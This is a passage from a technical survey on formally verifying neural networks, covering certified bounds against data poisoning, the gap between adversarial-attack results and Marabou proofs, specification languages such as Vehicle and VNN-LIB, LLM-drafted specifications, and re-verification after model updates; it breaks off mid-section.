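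*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) also computes an upper limit, from boxes in which every network is unsafe. This proof is easier because it needs only one input on which every network in the box fails. For example, at x = 0.5, every tent with a above 1.2 exceeds 0.6, which rules out 2.3% of the draws.

For control systems, *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) replaces the probability of safety with a guarantee. It proves that the system stays safe indefinitely if every draw of the weights falls inside a given box, and the controller discards any draw outside the box and draws again.

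Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024) explain in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* that the exact methods for fixed weights can't be used directly here, because the problem contains products of unknown weights. Their search for safe boxes gave limits up to 40% tighter than earlier ones on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Bounding everything that training could produce

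The boxes so far show how far a trained network's weights can safely move. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from the training data and computes a box containing all the weights that training could have produced if someone had altered, removed or replaced up to n examples. If every network in this box satisfies a property, no such change to the data could have broken it.

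In the first section, a single step of size 0.8 trained the tent from a = 3 and b = −3.5. Suppose an attacker can change the correct output at x = 1 from 0 to any number t between −0.1 and 0.1. The step then ends at a = 2 + 0.8t and b = −4 + 0.4t, so a lies between 1.92 and 2.08, and b between −4.04 and −3.96. Every tent with a and b in these ranges has a peak between 0.96 and 1.04, so the attacker could not have produced a network that obeys the pressure limit of 0.5.

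A second training step leaves the true weights unchanged, because each tent already fits its own version of the data exactly. Interval bounds don't record that the output matches the target. They put both between −0.1 and 0.1 at x = 1, which allows a prediction error as large as 0.2 and widens the range for a to between 1.76 and 2.24. The error in the bounds then roughly doubles with every step, and after ten steps they place a only within 82 of its true middle value. This is an extreme case, since half of the data is under attack, but it shows why the method needs short training runs and large batches.

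When only n examples in a batch may change, the program finds the n changes that would move each weight furthest up and furthest down. It does this separately for each weight, so it may use different altered examples for different weights. The resulting bounds are valid but can be wider than necessary. A replaced example could in theory move a weight any distance, so when examples can be replaced, training has to cap each one's influence.

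Sosnin and colleagues measured the looseness on a model with ten weights and 128 training points, one of which might have the wrong label. Interval bounds took 2.2 seconds to compute, and the widths of the ten weights' ranges added up to 339.7. An exact calculation that treated all 14 training steps as one optimization problem took 54 minutes and reduced the total to 15.3. Splitting the problem into windows of five steps was slower and looser than the exact calculation, taking 15 hours and giving a total of 52.2.

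If only one label could be wrong, we can retrain the model once for each of the 128 possibilities. Retraining this way confirmed that the exact ranges were correct. But if any ten labels could be wrong, there are about 227 trillion combinations, so we need a method that covers them all at once.

For larger networks, they used interval bounds and usually retrained only the last layers. One network learned to separate normal from abnormal retinal scans, then learned a new type of abnormality from batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed the new type. At least 600 scans per batch would have to be mislabelled before the guaranteed accuracy fell to the network's accuracy before it saw the new type. For a network that predicts steering angles for self-driving cars, the guarantee weakened quickly as the possible errors in the labels grew.

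A much simpler defence against poisoned data gave stronger guarantees on MNIST. It trains 3,000 networks on separate parts of the data and lets them vote, so one bad example can affect only one vote. This took about 20 hours, while Sosnin and colleagues needed a few seconds for a single network.

The same bounds could help when people ask a company to delete their data. If a prediction provably stays the same when any n training examples are removed, the company could keep using the network for that prediction until it has received n requests. This guarantee applies only to retraining from the same starting weights with the remaining data in the same order, because the method fixes both.

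That assumption leaves out the random start, which alone determined whether the tent in the third section stayed within the limit. Sosnin and colleagues say bounds could also cover different starts, but they would be looser and take more computation.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier work that enclosed the possible trained weights in a box. Such a box can contain combinations of weights that no version of the data would produce. The newer method excludes them by putting the possible changes to the data, every training step and the final test into one optimization problem, but it still assumes fixed starting weights. When the solver finishes, it gives either the most damaging attack or a proof that no attack succeeds. So far it has done this only for small linear models.

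## Whether surviving attacks predicts passing a proof

Attacking a network usually takes much less computation than proving something about it. In their 2026 experiments with small image classifiers, Flinkow and colleagues spent about 89 hours on training and 211 hours on verification. Many developers therefore stop at attacks. If an attack breaks the old network on most images and the new one on only a few, they accept the new one as an improvement. People who want a guarantee object that the attack may have missed counterexamples on the other images. The choice between attacks and proofs would matter much less if networks that survive attacks nearly always passed the proof too.

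### How far each figure can be wrong

An attack can miss a counterexample, but any it finds is real, so attack-tested satisfaction can be too high but never too low. Verified satisfaction can be too low, because a case that runs out of time counts as unproved even when the property holds. On the same cases, the true share of images for which the property holds therefore lies within these limits:

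share proved ≤ true share ≤ share that survives the attack

true share ≤ share proved + share undecided

Suppose an attack breaks the property on 20 of 100 images. A verifier proves the property for 50 images, finds counterexamples for 30 and runs out of time on the other 20. The property then holds for between 50% and 70% of the images, so the 80% that survived the attack is at least 10 points too high an estimate.

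The verified share can also be too low because a tool may count borderline values as violations. To prove y ≤ 0.5, a verifier looks for an input with y > 0.5. Marabou, the verifier in the 2026 experiments, cannot handle strict inequalities, so it looks for y ≥ 0.5 and counts an output of exactly 0.5 as a violation. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, calls this unsound. For a "for every" property, though, the only error it can cause is a false counterexample. Any proof is still correct, because if no output is 0.5 or more, none is above 0.5.

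### The 2026 experiments

Flinkow and colleagues trained networks on data alone and with seven logics, including DL2, Gödel logic, the STL logic of Varnai and Dimarogonas, and their own Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL). They then attacked and verified each network on the rule it had been trained for. Three of the rules were:

- **Digits** (MNIST, ε = 0.2): the correct digit keeps the highest score.
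- **Clothing and footwear** (Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1): the correct label of a clothing item scores at least as high as every footwear label, and the other way round.
- **Dice** (ε = 4/255): for each pair of opposite faces, the network reports exactly one as visible.

The dice data consist of 340 photographs, 68 of them for testing. The attack was AutoPGD, a version of PGD that needs less tuning. It used 20 steps and two restarts, or 30 steps and three restarts for the dice. Marabou had a time limit of 30 seconds per case and checked only a random sample of the test images. Judging by the percentages, the sample was probably 100 images for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and all 68 for the dice.

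Each network trained with a logic faced two attacks. One followed the loss of that same logic, and the other followed QLL's loss. All figures are percentages, and ± gives the standard deviation over five training runs.

| Rule | Trained with | Accuracy | Survives own logic's attack | Survives QLL attack | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Data only | 97.6 | – | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
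| Digits | DL2 | 97.1 | 70.4 ± 34.0 | 23.1 ± 20.3 | 10.4 ± 21.6 | 26.4 ± 32.8 |
| Digits | Gödel | 97.5 | 94.7 ± 1.6 | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.4 ± 0.5 |
| Digits | QLL | 96.1 | 67.7 ± 4.0 | 67.8 ± 4.0 | 46.0 ± 23.2 | 30.0 ± 28.8 |
| Clothing | Data only | 87.4 | – | 35.8 ± 11.1 | 19.0 ± 0.0 | 1.8 ± 2.5 |
| Clothing | DL2 | 86.9 | 99.8 ± 0.0 | 61.8 ± 7.8 | 31.0 ± 19.0 | 36.6 ± 11.8 |
| Clothing | STL | 87.2 | 99.8 ± 0.0 | 56.2 ± 6.7 | 25.8 ± 11.9 | 35.0 ± 5.5 |
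| Clothing | QLL | 85.2 | 99.0 ± 0.3 | 99.0 ± 0.3 | 87.2 ± 12.3 | 12.0 ± 11.7 |
| Dice | Data only | 83.8 | – | 25.6 ± 7.2 | 6.2 ± 6.2 | 5.6 ± 3.0 |
| Dice | DL2 | 83.7 | 90.0 ± 4.5 | 34.1 ± 13.4 | 3.2 ± 3.0 | 6.5 ± 6.7 |
| Dice | Gödel | 83.4 | 85.8 ± 4.5 | 24.5 ± 9.5 | 2.9 ± 4.2 | 10.3 ± 2.1 |
| Dice | STL | 82.9 | 41.8 ± 12.7 | 44.7 ± 16.1 | 10.6 ± 9.1 | 4.4 ± 2.1 |
| Dice | QLL | 82.5 | 51.5 ± 14.4 | 49.7 ± 15.3 | 14.7 ± 10.3 | 5.9 ± 5.4 |

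### Weak attacks

The networks trained with Gödel logic show that surviving an attack can be misleading. On the digits, they survived the Gödel attack on 94.7% of images, the highest figure for that rule, but Marabou proved none of the cases. They survived the QLL attack on only 0.3% of images.

The first attack failed because Gödel's "implies" has the value 1 whenever the rule holds, so its slope is zero on every image that the network classifies correctly. The search then has no direction to follow, as with DL2's penalty on the tent at x = 0.1. The attack did hardly any better than random pixel changes, under which these networks also kept the right label 95.3% of the time.

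Flinkow and colleagues argue that the gap between how often networks survive attacks and how often they pass proofs is consistently smaller with QLL. That is mostly true when each network faces an attack based on the logic it was trained with. When all the networks face the QLL attack, those trained with Gödel logic have almost no gap on the digits, because they fail both tests. QLL's clearer advantages are that networks trained with it pass the proof in many more cases and that its loss makes a much better attack.

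Even the better attack predicts proofs well only for some rules. On the digits, every figure for the QLL attack lies within the range that Marabou's results allow. With DL2, for example, the true share is between 10.4% and 36.8%, and the attack gives 23.1%. On the clothing rule, the attack agrees similarly well with Marabou for the three logics, but not for the networks trained on data alone.

On the dice photographs, the attack misses many counterexamples. The networks trained with QLL survived it on 49.7% of the photographs, but Marabou proved the rule for 14.7% and left 5.9% undecided, so the rule holds for at most 20.6%. On average, Marabou found counterexamples for about 20 of the 68 photographs on which the attack had found none. The time limit can't explain this gap, because the 20.6% already counts the undecided cases as if the rule held.

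A smaller region makes proofs much easier. When Flinkow and colleagues halved ε at verification, without retraining, the proved share on the clothing rule rose from 31.0% to 85.6% for DL2. With QLL, the share on the digits rose from 46.0% to 88.2%. Similarly, in Vehicle's tutorial *Property-Driven Training*, the number of images proved robust for another small Fashion-MNIST network fell from 413 of 500 to 149, then 19, then none as ε grew. Engineers who need a proof for a certain ε may therefore do better to train for a larger one. This won't help every network, since those trained with Gödel logic still had no proofs on the digits at half the ε.

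### Spreads and headline figures

Each average covers only five runs, and some combine very different networks. DL2's proved share on the digits averages 10.4% with a standard deviation of 21.6. With five runs, such a large spread around such a low average means that one network passed the proof on about half of the images and the other four on almost none. QLL's proved share, which averages 46.0%, also varies widely, but the time limit probably causes part of that variation, because the undecided share varies just as much.

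The clothing figures are inflated for every network. The rule covers five kinds of clothing and three of footwear, so trousers and bags, which make up a fifth of Fashion-MNIST, pass automatically. The networks trained on data alone scored 19.0% with no spread, probably because the sample contained 19 images of trousers or bags and Marabou proved none of the others. If so, the proved share of the remaining 81 images is about 15% for DL2 and 84% for QLL, which makes QLL's lead even clearer.

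Flinkow and colleagues report a proved share of 97.4% for QLL on this rule in their summary of results, but 87.2% in their main table. The summary uses a value of 1 for QLL's hardness parameter p, and the main table uses 5. (The spread for p = 1 is 2.7 in the summary and 2.5 in the full results, probably a slip.) They also tried p = 2 and p = 10, which gave 90.4% and 88.0%. Choosing the best of four settings makes QLL look slightly better, but even the worst is far above DL2's 31.0%.

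Their claim that QLL gives substantially more proofs on every rule is too strong. An easier dice rule requires only that the network never report two opposite faces together. On this rule, STL's best setting reached 82.4% and QLL's best reached 82.9%, a difference well within the spread. With both parameters at 5, STL reached 73.5% and QLL 69.7%.

### Robust in one sense but not in another

Sometimes a network fails a proof because its training aimed at a different definition of robustness. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, compared four definitions. Each applies to every input x within ε of an example x̂:

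- **Classification robustness**: the correct label has the highest score.
- **Strong classification robustness**: the correct label's score is at least η.
- **Standard robustness**: the output differs from the output at x̂ by at most δ.
- **Lipschitz robustness**: the output differs from the output at x̂ by at most L times the distance from x to x̂.

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = εL, because the input can move by at most ε. Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if the scores are probabilities and η is above 0.5, since no other label can then have a higher probability.

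Standard and classification robustness do not imply each other. Casadio and colleagues give the example of an unclear digit that a network classifies as a 7 with 51% probability. If a small change to the image lowers this to 49% and makes 9 the top label, the label changes although the output barely does. If the probability of a 7 instead jumps to 91%, the output changes a lot but the label stays the same. They consider standard robustness the better requirement here, because the network should be allowed to change the label of an image near the boundary between two labels.

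They then trained small Fashion-MNIST networks for different definitions and ran Marabou on 200 test images, with ε = 0.1, δ = 10 and L = 10. The table gives the percentage of images for which each definition held:

| Training aim | Classification | Standard | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Strong classification | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Standard | 2.0 | 65.8 | 0.0 |
| Lipschitz | 34.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

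Training for standard robustness worked well for that property but barely helped to keep the label correct. Training for Lipschitz robustness did best on the other two properties but scored zero on Lipschitz robustness itself. Casadio and colleagues conclude that engineers should train for a stronger property than the one they need to prove. The advice is useful, but the experiment exaggerates the benefit because the Lipschitz rule was also much stricter. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, it allowed the output to change by at most 1, while the standard rule allowed 10. Casadio and colleagues also describe Lipschitz robustness as not yet feasible for verifiers such as Marabou, so the zeros may partly reflect the limits of the verifier.

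The poor result for strong classification robustness probably arose because the threshold η was 0.52, while these networks produced scores between −100 and 100 instead of probabilities. A correct label with a score of 0.6 passes, even if another label scores 5. The 2026 experiments also applied this rule to raw scores, and Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prevent label changes. A proof of "strong" robustness in their results therefore doesn't show that the network keeps the right label.

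### Why QLL's networks pass more often

The rule is still useful for testing the explanation Flinkow and colleagues favour for QLL's success, which is that its penalty keeps its slope after a rule holds. On the digits, with ε = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.7, DL2's penalty for a score of y for the correct digit is max(0.7 − y, 0), while QLL's is 0.7 − y. The two penalties differ only when y is above 0.7, and the rule has no "and" or "or" to complicate the comparison.

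DL2's networks survived their own attack on every image, but Marabou proved the rule for only 24.2% and left 29.2% undecided. QLL's networks survived both attacks on every image, and Marabou proved the rule for 93.4% and left 6.6% undecided. These add up to 100%, so Marabou found no counterexamples, and surviving the attacks may have correctly predicted that the rule holds for every image. STL uses the same formula as QLL for a single comparison and got the same results.

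This is good evidence that the persistent gradient matters, but it could help in two ways. It may lead the attack to worse inputs during training, or it may keep pushing scores further above the threshold, which leaves a margin that makes proofs easier. Training with DL2's penalty on inputs found by QLL's attack would help separate the two effects. Raising DL2's threshold above 0.7 would show how much a margin alone helps.

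The explanation also does not account for some results. STL keeps its gradient after a rule holds, and its "and" approaches the maximum as its parameter grows, as QLL's does. Yet on the digits, Marabou proved 0.0% of cases for STL and left only 4.0% undecided, compared with 46.0% proved for QLL. Flinkow and colleagues point out that STL's gradients differ more from those of the maximum, so its corrections are less accurately directed at the worst violation. That is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

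They also say that their results confirm the value of shadow-lifting, the property that improving any one condition improves an "and". But the product logic has this property too, and Marabou proved none of the digit cases for it or the other fuzzy logics. The experiments can't separate the effect of shadow-lifting from the effects of the range of values each logic uses and how closely its "and" approximates the maximum. Flinkow and colleagues list the lack of an adequate explanation as their biggest limitation.

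### What would settle the matter

A proved limit linking the training loss to satisfaction of the rule would be the best answer, because engineers could then read a guarantee from the loss without running a verifier. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, prove part of this. At any single input, they show that the degree to which a network satisfies a formula is

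e^(−loss)

and that this equals the degree to which the formula can be proved in their logic. A loss of 0.5 gives about 0.61, a loss of 0 gives 1, and negative losses give more than 1. Every reduction in the loss therefore has a logical meaning, whereas DL2's theorem covers only the case where the penalty is exactly zero.

But the theorem doesn't cover "for every x" over a continuous range of inputs. Training relies on an attack to choose x, and the theorem doesn't limit how much worse the result could be on an input the attack missed. Capucci and colleagues plan to extend the logic with "soft" versions of "for every", based on integrals over the inputs. An ordinary average would not be enough, because it can be very good even when a few inputs break the rule badly.

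Interval training already provides a limit of the right kind, but it reduces accuracy. An equivalent for QLL would have to bound the difference between the worst input and the one the attack found, and be tight enough to be useful on networks trained without interval bounds.

Experiments on larger networks would show whether QLL keeps its advantage. The networks in the 2026 study have two convolutional layers with only four and eight channels, and Flinkow and colleagues call the experiments "purely demonstrative". A faster verifier with a longer time limit would reduce the number of undecided cases, and running the attack and the proof on the same images would make the two figures comparable. The comparison should also include certified training, which targets the proof more directly than any of the seven logics but is missing from the study.

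## Who writes the specification, and whether it says what was meant

An attack and a proof both test a network against a written rule, so neither can show that the rule is wrong. Penalties, correction layers and safe weight regions also start from a written rule, and only gathering more data works without one.

Critics can object that engineers use neural networks where nobody can write such a rule. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) gives the example of a car that must slow down whenever a stop sign comes into view. To write this rule in terms of pixels, someone would have to describe every position, shape and angle in which a stop sign can appear, and anyone who could do that could program the detector directly. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem.

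The objection is much weaker for control than for perception. The ACAS Xu networks imitate a table that already listed the advice, and their rules refer to distances, angles and speeds. A rule doesn't have to define the whole task. "A longer queue never means a shorter delay" excludes many bad networks without specifying any delay. The stop sign rule is harder to write because even its "if" part needs a definition of a stop sign.

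### Examples as the specification

The usual approach is to let the data define what is correct. The specification lists small regions around labelled examples, and every input in a region must get that example's label. Most robustness proofs use this approach, which Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) call "data as specification" in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*.

These regions cover very little of the space of possible images. On MNIST with ε = 0.2, each pixel can vary over at most 0.4 of its full range, so one region contains at most 0.4⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻³¹², of that space. The regions around all 60,000 training images together contain at most about 10⁻³⁰⁷. Nearly everything outside them is noise that nobody needs to classify, so a fairer measure is the share of new digits that fall inside a region, which Geng and colleagues put at 0%.

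In one example, a handwritten 1 from the test set differs from its closest training image by 0.53 in at least one pixel. A misclassified image lies only 0.2 from that training image. Any region around the training image large enough to reach the new digit would also include the misclassified image, so the proof would fail with any verifier. A verifier can still check each new image as it arrives, but nobody has labelled that image, so the proof doesn't show that the answer is right.

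A global specification covers every input instead. A fairness specification, for example, can require that f(x) equal f(x′) whenever x and x′ describe two people who differ only in sex. Robustness is harder to state globally, because the label has to change somewhere between a 1 and a 7. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a version that makes an exception near such boundaries. For instance, it can require that whenever the network is confident about x, every x′ within ε of x gets the same label.

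This rule applies to images that nobody has collected, but it doesn't determine which label is right. A network that confidently calls every image a 3 satisfies it. Global rules are most useful when their terms have a meaning outside the network, such as a distance in feet or a person's sex.

### Patterns inside the network

Geng and colleagues (2023) look for a better specification inside the trained network. For each digit, they count how often each ReLU is on across that digit's training images. A ReLU that is on for at least a share δ of those images must be on in the digit's pattern, and one that is off for at least that share must be off. The other ReLUs may be either. A verifier then tries to prove that the network assigns the digit's label to every possible image that follows the pattern.

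Lowering δ makes the pattern stricter, because more ReLUs qualify and an image has to match all of them. These are the results for the digit 1, which has 1,135 test images:

| δ | Images of a 1 that follow the pattern | Images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 (99%) | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 (84%) | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 (40%) | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 (11%) | 0 |

With δ = 0.99, the verifier Marabou proved that every image following the pattern for 1 is classified as a 1. This pattern covers 84% of the test images of that digit, up from 0%. The patterns for the other nine digits match between 71% and 82% of their test images. Marabou also helped prove that no image can follow the patterns of two digits at once.

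The method is partly circular. The proof shows that the network answers 1 when its neurons behave as they usually do for a 1, not that the image is a 1. If someone had swapped the labels of the 1s and 7s before training, the program would have found equally good patterns and the same proofs would have succeeded. Only the labelled test images connect the pattern to handwriting.

The patterns also leave some counterexamples out of the specification, though the network still misclassifies them. Geng and colleagues took seven MNIST cases in which an attack had already found a misclassified image near the original. When they considered only images that follow the pattern, Marabou proved for all seven cases that no image within ε = 0.05 of the original is misclassified.

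The proof is still informative, because it can fail. With δ = 1.00, Marabou found images that follow the pattern for 1 but get another label. Proved patterns could also filter images while the network is running, with any image that follows no pattern going to a person. The 2024 paper tries to let more images through the filter by finding the smallest set of ReLUs for which the proof still succeeds. But nobody can set a pattern as a requirement in advance, because it doesn't exist until the network has been trained, and retraining changes it.

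### A second network as the definition

Xie and colleagues propose using another trained network to define what an image shows. If f controls the car and g detects stop signs, the rule becomes

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

They call g a specification network. A verifier can treat f and g as one large network, so it needs few new methods.

If this property holds for every image, then f can miss a stop sign only where g misses it too. So if g misses 2% of signs, f misses at most 2%. We can find out how good g is only by testing it on labelled images. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, preferably with a different design, so that the two don't share systematic errors. They also suggest that regulators or certification bodies could supply networks like g.

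The rule also forces f to copy g's false alarms. If an attacker can make g detect a stop sign in a picture of a tree, f must brake for that tree. An engineer who trusts g enough to use this rule could connect g directly to the brakes, much like the correction layers described earlier.

The experiments were small. On MNIST, f and g each had three hidden layers of ten neurons, and each g recognized one digit. No f agreed with its g on every image, although one case ran out of time. On traffic signs shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels, every f passed. Xie and colleagues think the low resolution explains this. The result is still surprising, because the property covers every possible image, including noise. A detector that never output "yes" would make the property true for any f, so the proofs mean little without evidence that the detectors work.

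A more convincing use is to restrict the proof to realistic inputs. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input, and it usually does this badly for inputs unlike its training data. Xie and colleagues required confident answers only where the autoencoder's error was small. The counterexamples they show look like digits, while those found without the restriction looked like noise. But the autoencoder may also reproduce some real images badly, and the proof would then leave them out without anyone noticing.

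### From metres to vectors

Even when people can write the rule, they write it in terms of physical quantities, such as distances in metres. The network instead receives a vector, a list of numbers that software has usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about the physical quantities with proofs about the vector.

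Part of the difficulty is that vectors can contain values with no meaning. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no input stored as 1 or 0. Listing the two values separately gives the verifier more cases to check, so people usually let the input take any value from 0 to 1. A proof over that range still holds for 0 and 1, but a counterexample at 0.97 is an input that can't occur.

Daggitt and colleagues divide the proof for a whole system into three statements:

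- Any controller that obeys a certain rule in metres keeps the whole system safe.
- Any network that obeys a matching rule about vectors gives a controller that obeys the rule in metres.
- The trained network obeys the rule about vectors.

A proof assistant suits the first statement and a neural network verifier suits the last. Their language, Vehicle, supplies the link between them.

### A car in a crosswind

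The example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, with a wind blowing across it. At each step, a sensor measures how far the car is from the centre line. The network receives the current reading s and the previous reading s′, and outputs c, the change in the car's sideways speed. The rule about the world is that the car never leaves the road, provided the wind speed changes by at most 1 per step and the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25.

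If the wind is steady and the network does nothing, the car drifts as far in the next step as it did in the last one. In their model, therefore,

next position = 2 · current position − previous position + c + change in wind

The network sees readings instead of positions. Replacing the positions by readings adds an error of at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75, and the wind adds at most 1. The edge of the road is 3 metres from the centre, which leaves 1.25 for the controller. It is therefore enough that

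−1.25 < c + 2s − s′ < 1.25

whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25, the largest readings possible on the road. If the last two positions were on the road, the next one is too, and the argument repeats for every later step. Daggitt and colleagues proved this part in Agda, a proof assistant.

Shortened and with simpler names, the controller's rule looks like this in Vehicle:

```
@network
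controller : Tensor Rat [2] -> Tensor Rat [1]

now = 0
before = 1

normalise x = foreach i . (x ! i + 4) / 8

onRoad x = forall i . -3.25 <= x ! i <= 3.25

steersBack x =
  let c = controller (normalise x) ! 0 in
  -1.25 < c + 2 * x ! now - x ! before < 1.25

@property
safe = forall x . onRoad x => steersBack x
```

The second line declares a network that takes two numbers and returns one, and "x ! now" selects the current reading. The limits are all in metres, so a road engineer can check them without knowing about neural networks. The "normalise" line records how the software rescales readings before the network receives them.

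For verification, Vehicle rewrites the rule in terms of the rescaled readings x₀ = (s + 4)/8 and x₁ = (s′ + 4)/8. Both now lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625, and the rule becomes

2.75 < 16x₀ − 8x₁ + c < 5.25

With the queries published in Daggitt and colleagues' paper, Marabou searches for an input that makes the middle expression at most 2.75, and for one that makes it at least 5.25. If neither exists, the network obeys the rule.

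For training, Vehicle turns the same text into a penalty. It uses the "onRoad" limits as the range to search for bad inputs and translates only the rest. With DL2, and leaving aside its small extra penalty for exact ties, the result is

max(−1.25 − t, 0) + max(t − 1.25, 0), where t = c + 2s − s′

Suppose the readings are 1 and then 2 metres, and an untrained network outputs c = 0. Then t is 3 and the penalty is 1.75. In Marabou's query, the same case would be x₀ = 0.75 and x₁ = 0.625, where the middle expression is 7, which is 1.75 above its limit. Vehicle would translate this counterexample back into metres. The car is drifting towards the edge at 1 metre per step, so it would reach 3 metres at the next step, and a change in the wind could push it to 4.

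Vehicle also exports the proved rule to Agda, which combines it with the proof about the road. Agda accepts Vehicle's report as long as the network file has not changed, and does not check Marabou's work itself. Daggitt and colleagues have proved that the penalty and the verifier's queries are logically equivalent in a general sense, but not that the export to Agda is correct.

### Mistakes that a larger proof can catch

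If the engineer had typed 3 instead of 3.25 in the "onRoad" line, Marabou could still prove the property, and nobody looking only at the network would notice the mistake. But the road proof would fail, because a car near the edge can produce a reading of 3.2, which the property would no longer cover. Connecting the network's property to a larger proof therefore tests whether the property is strong enough.

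Nothing tests the rule about the road in the same way. The model lets the wind grow by 1 at every step without limit, so the car eventually needs an equally large sideways speed to cancel it. Because the car never leaves the road, the rule also allows it to swerve more than 2 metres from side to side at every step in still air, even though a passenger would object.

The example also gives the critics some support, because the formula c = s′ − 2s makes t exactly zero, so one line of ordinary code satisfies the rule better than most networks would. Daggitt and colleagues call the car a toy and note that a practical controller would also have to avoid obstacles and reach its destination. The written rule would then cover only safety, and the network would learn the rest in training. They also accept that Vehicle is hard to apply to vision and language, where a suitable specification is usually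 missing.

### What the common formats can express

CAISAR, another language of this kind, is based on an older language for verifying ordinary programs. It can send one specification to many verifiers and link it to a data set. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, CAISAR doesn't address training or the embedding gap, while Vehicle connects to far fewer tools. Vehicle is also limited to what Marabou accepts, so it rejects rules that have non-linear conditions or mix "for every" with "there exists".

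Most verifiers read a simpler format, VNN-LIB. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, set out the new version:

| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Networks in one query | One | Several, including copies of the same one |
| Inputs and outputs | One list of each | Any number |
| Values inside the network | No | Yes |
| Type of number | Not stated | Declared |
| Exact definition of the language | No | Yes, formalized in Agda |
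| "For every" and "there exists" | No | No |

A specification that can refer to two copies of the same network can express fairness, or the requirement that an output always rises with an input. One that can refer to values inside the network can describe activation patterns, and one that can refer to several networks can use specification networks. With version 1.0, people had to merge the networks into a single file first, so the file they verified was not the one they used.

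An engineer who declares the type of number as "real" explicitly permits the verifier to ignore rounding.

A query in version 2.0 still describes a counterexample instead of a rule, so the engineer, or a tool such as Vehicle, must first negate the rule. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that one line of mathematics about robustness became a couple of thousand lines in version 1.0. Version 2.0 still has no way to express "for every pixel", so queries will stay long and people will need other languages to write them.

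### Letting language models write the rules

If writing specifications is the bottleneck, language models could draft them from ordinary English. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) reports good results on three systems that combine software with physical machinery. The larger tests are on ordinary programs.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models 903 faulty C programs and their English requirements without mentioning that the programs were faulty. A faithful specification should make the proof fail, since the program doesn't do what the requirement asks. An automatic check classified the models' specifications as faithful for only 24% to 26% of the programs.

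That figure is probably too low for the best model, GPT-5.5. The check could not classify the model's specification for a third of the programs, and Wang and colleagues had switched off the models' extended reasoning. Newer models may also do much better.

The way the drafts failed is more worrying than the exact rate. For each model, between 33 and 83 faulty programs passed the specifications the model had written for them. In more than half of these cases, the model had copied the program's mistake into the specification. On correct programs, the models produced more provable specifications when they saw only the code (22.7%) than when they also saw the requirement (18.5%). A specification that repeats the program is easy to prove but useless for finding mistakes, much like an activation pattern from a network with swapped labels. This kind of copying is less of a concern for neural networks,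 which have no readable code.

A low score can also reflect a weak prover. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) checked draft specifications for 164 small programming problems against test cases. A draft passed if a language model could prove that the draft accepted the correct answers and could not prove that it accepted a wrong one. The best drafts, written by Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed for 28% of the problems. But specifications written by human experts passed the tests of correct answers for only 30%, so the prover's weakness lowered both scores.

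### Testing the rules themselves

Researchers could test whether written rules are good enough in a particular field. Experts would write the rules using only the first half of a record of failures, such as near misses between aircraft, and other people would count how many of the later failures broke a rule. If most did, the critics would be wrong about that field, but if few did, a proof that a network follows the rules would be weak evidence that it is safe.

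The specification also must not count good decisions as violations. ACAS Xu's property 2 did, since its 35 violations later turned out to be acceptable. Engineers could check a specification more quickly by deliberately training a faulty network, with no examples of a known hazard, and seeing whether it violates the specification.

For stop signs, the evidence has to come from testing the specification network. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one sign in a million, testers would need about three million independent examples with no misses. They would have to collect this data only once, because they could use the same specification network to check every new version of the car's network for as long as stop signs and road conditions stay the same.

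## Whether a proof or an approval still holds after the model changes

A specification can stay the same for years while the network it applies to changes every month. One way to avoid problems is to freeze the network once someone has approved it. *Reference-Tail Trust* (Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez, 2026) gives a good reason to be cautious about updates, which can improve a network on average and still introduce errors on inputs where people already rely on the old answers.

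Others reply that a frozen network keeps its faults. Flinkow and colleagues (2023) write that autonomous systems should be able to correct themselves and keep improving. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) points to two safety guidelines for automated driving, ISO TR 4804 and UL 4600, that recommend watching for abnormal cases on the road. When one turns up, engineers should improve the network, which changes its weights.

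### What a changed weight does to a proof

A tent network with a = 0.8 and b = −1.6 has a peak of 0.4, so a verifier can prove the pressure limit y ≤ 0.5. If retraining changes the weights to a = 0.9 and b = −1.8, the peak rises to 0.45. The limit still holds, but the old proof does not show this because it used the old value of a.

Strictly speaking, a proof that did not cover a region of safe weights no longer applies once any weight changes. The practical question is how much of the old work can help prove the property again.

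### Checking one layer at a time

Cheng and Yan store the ranges that the old proof computed for the neurons and check whether the new network stays within them.

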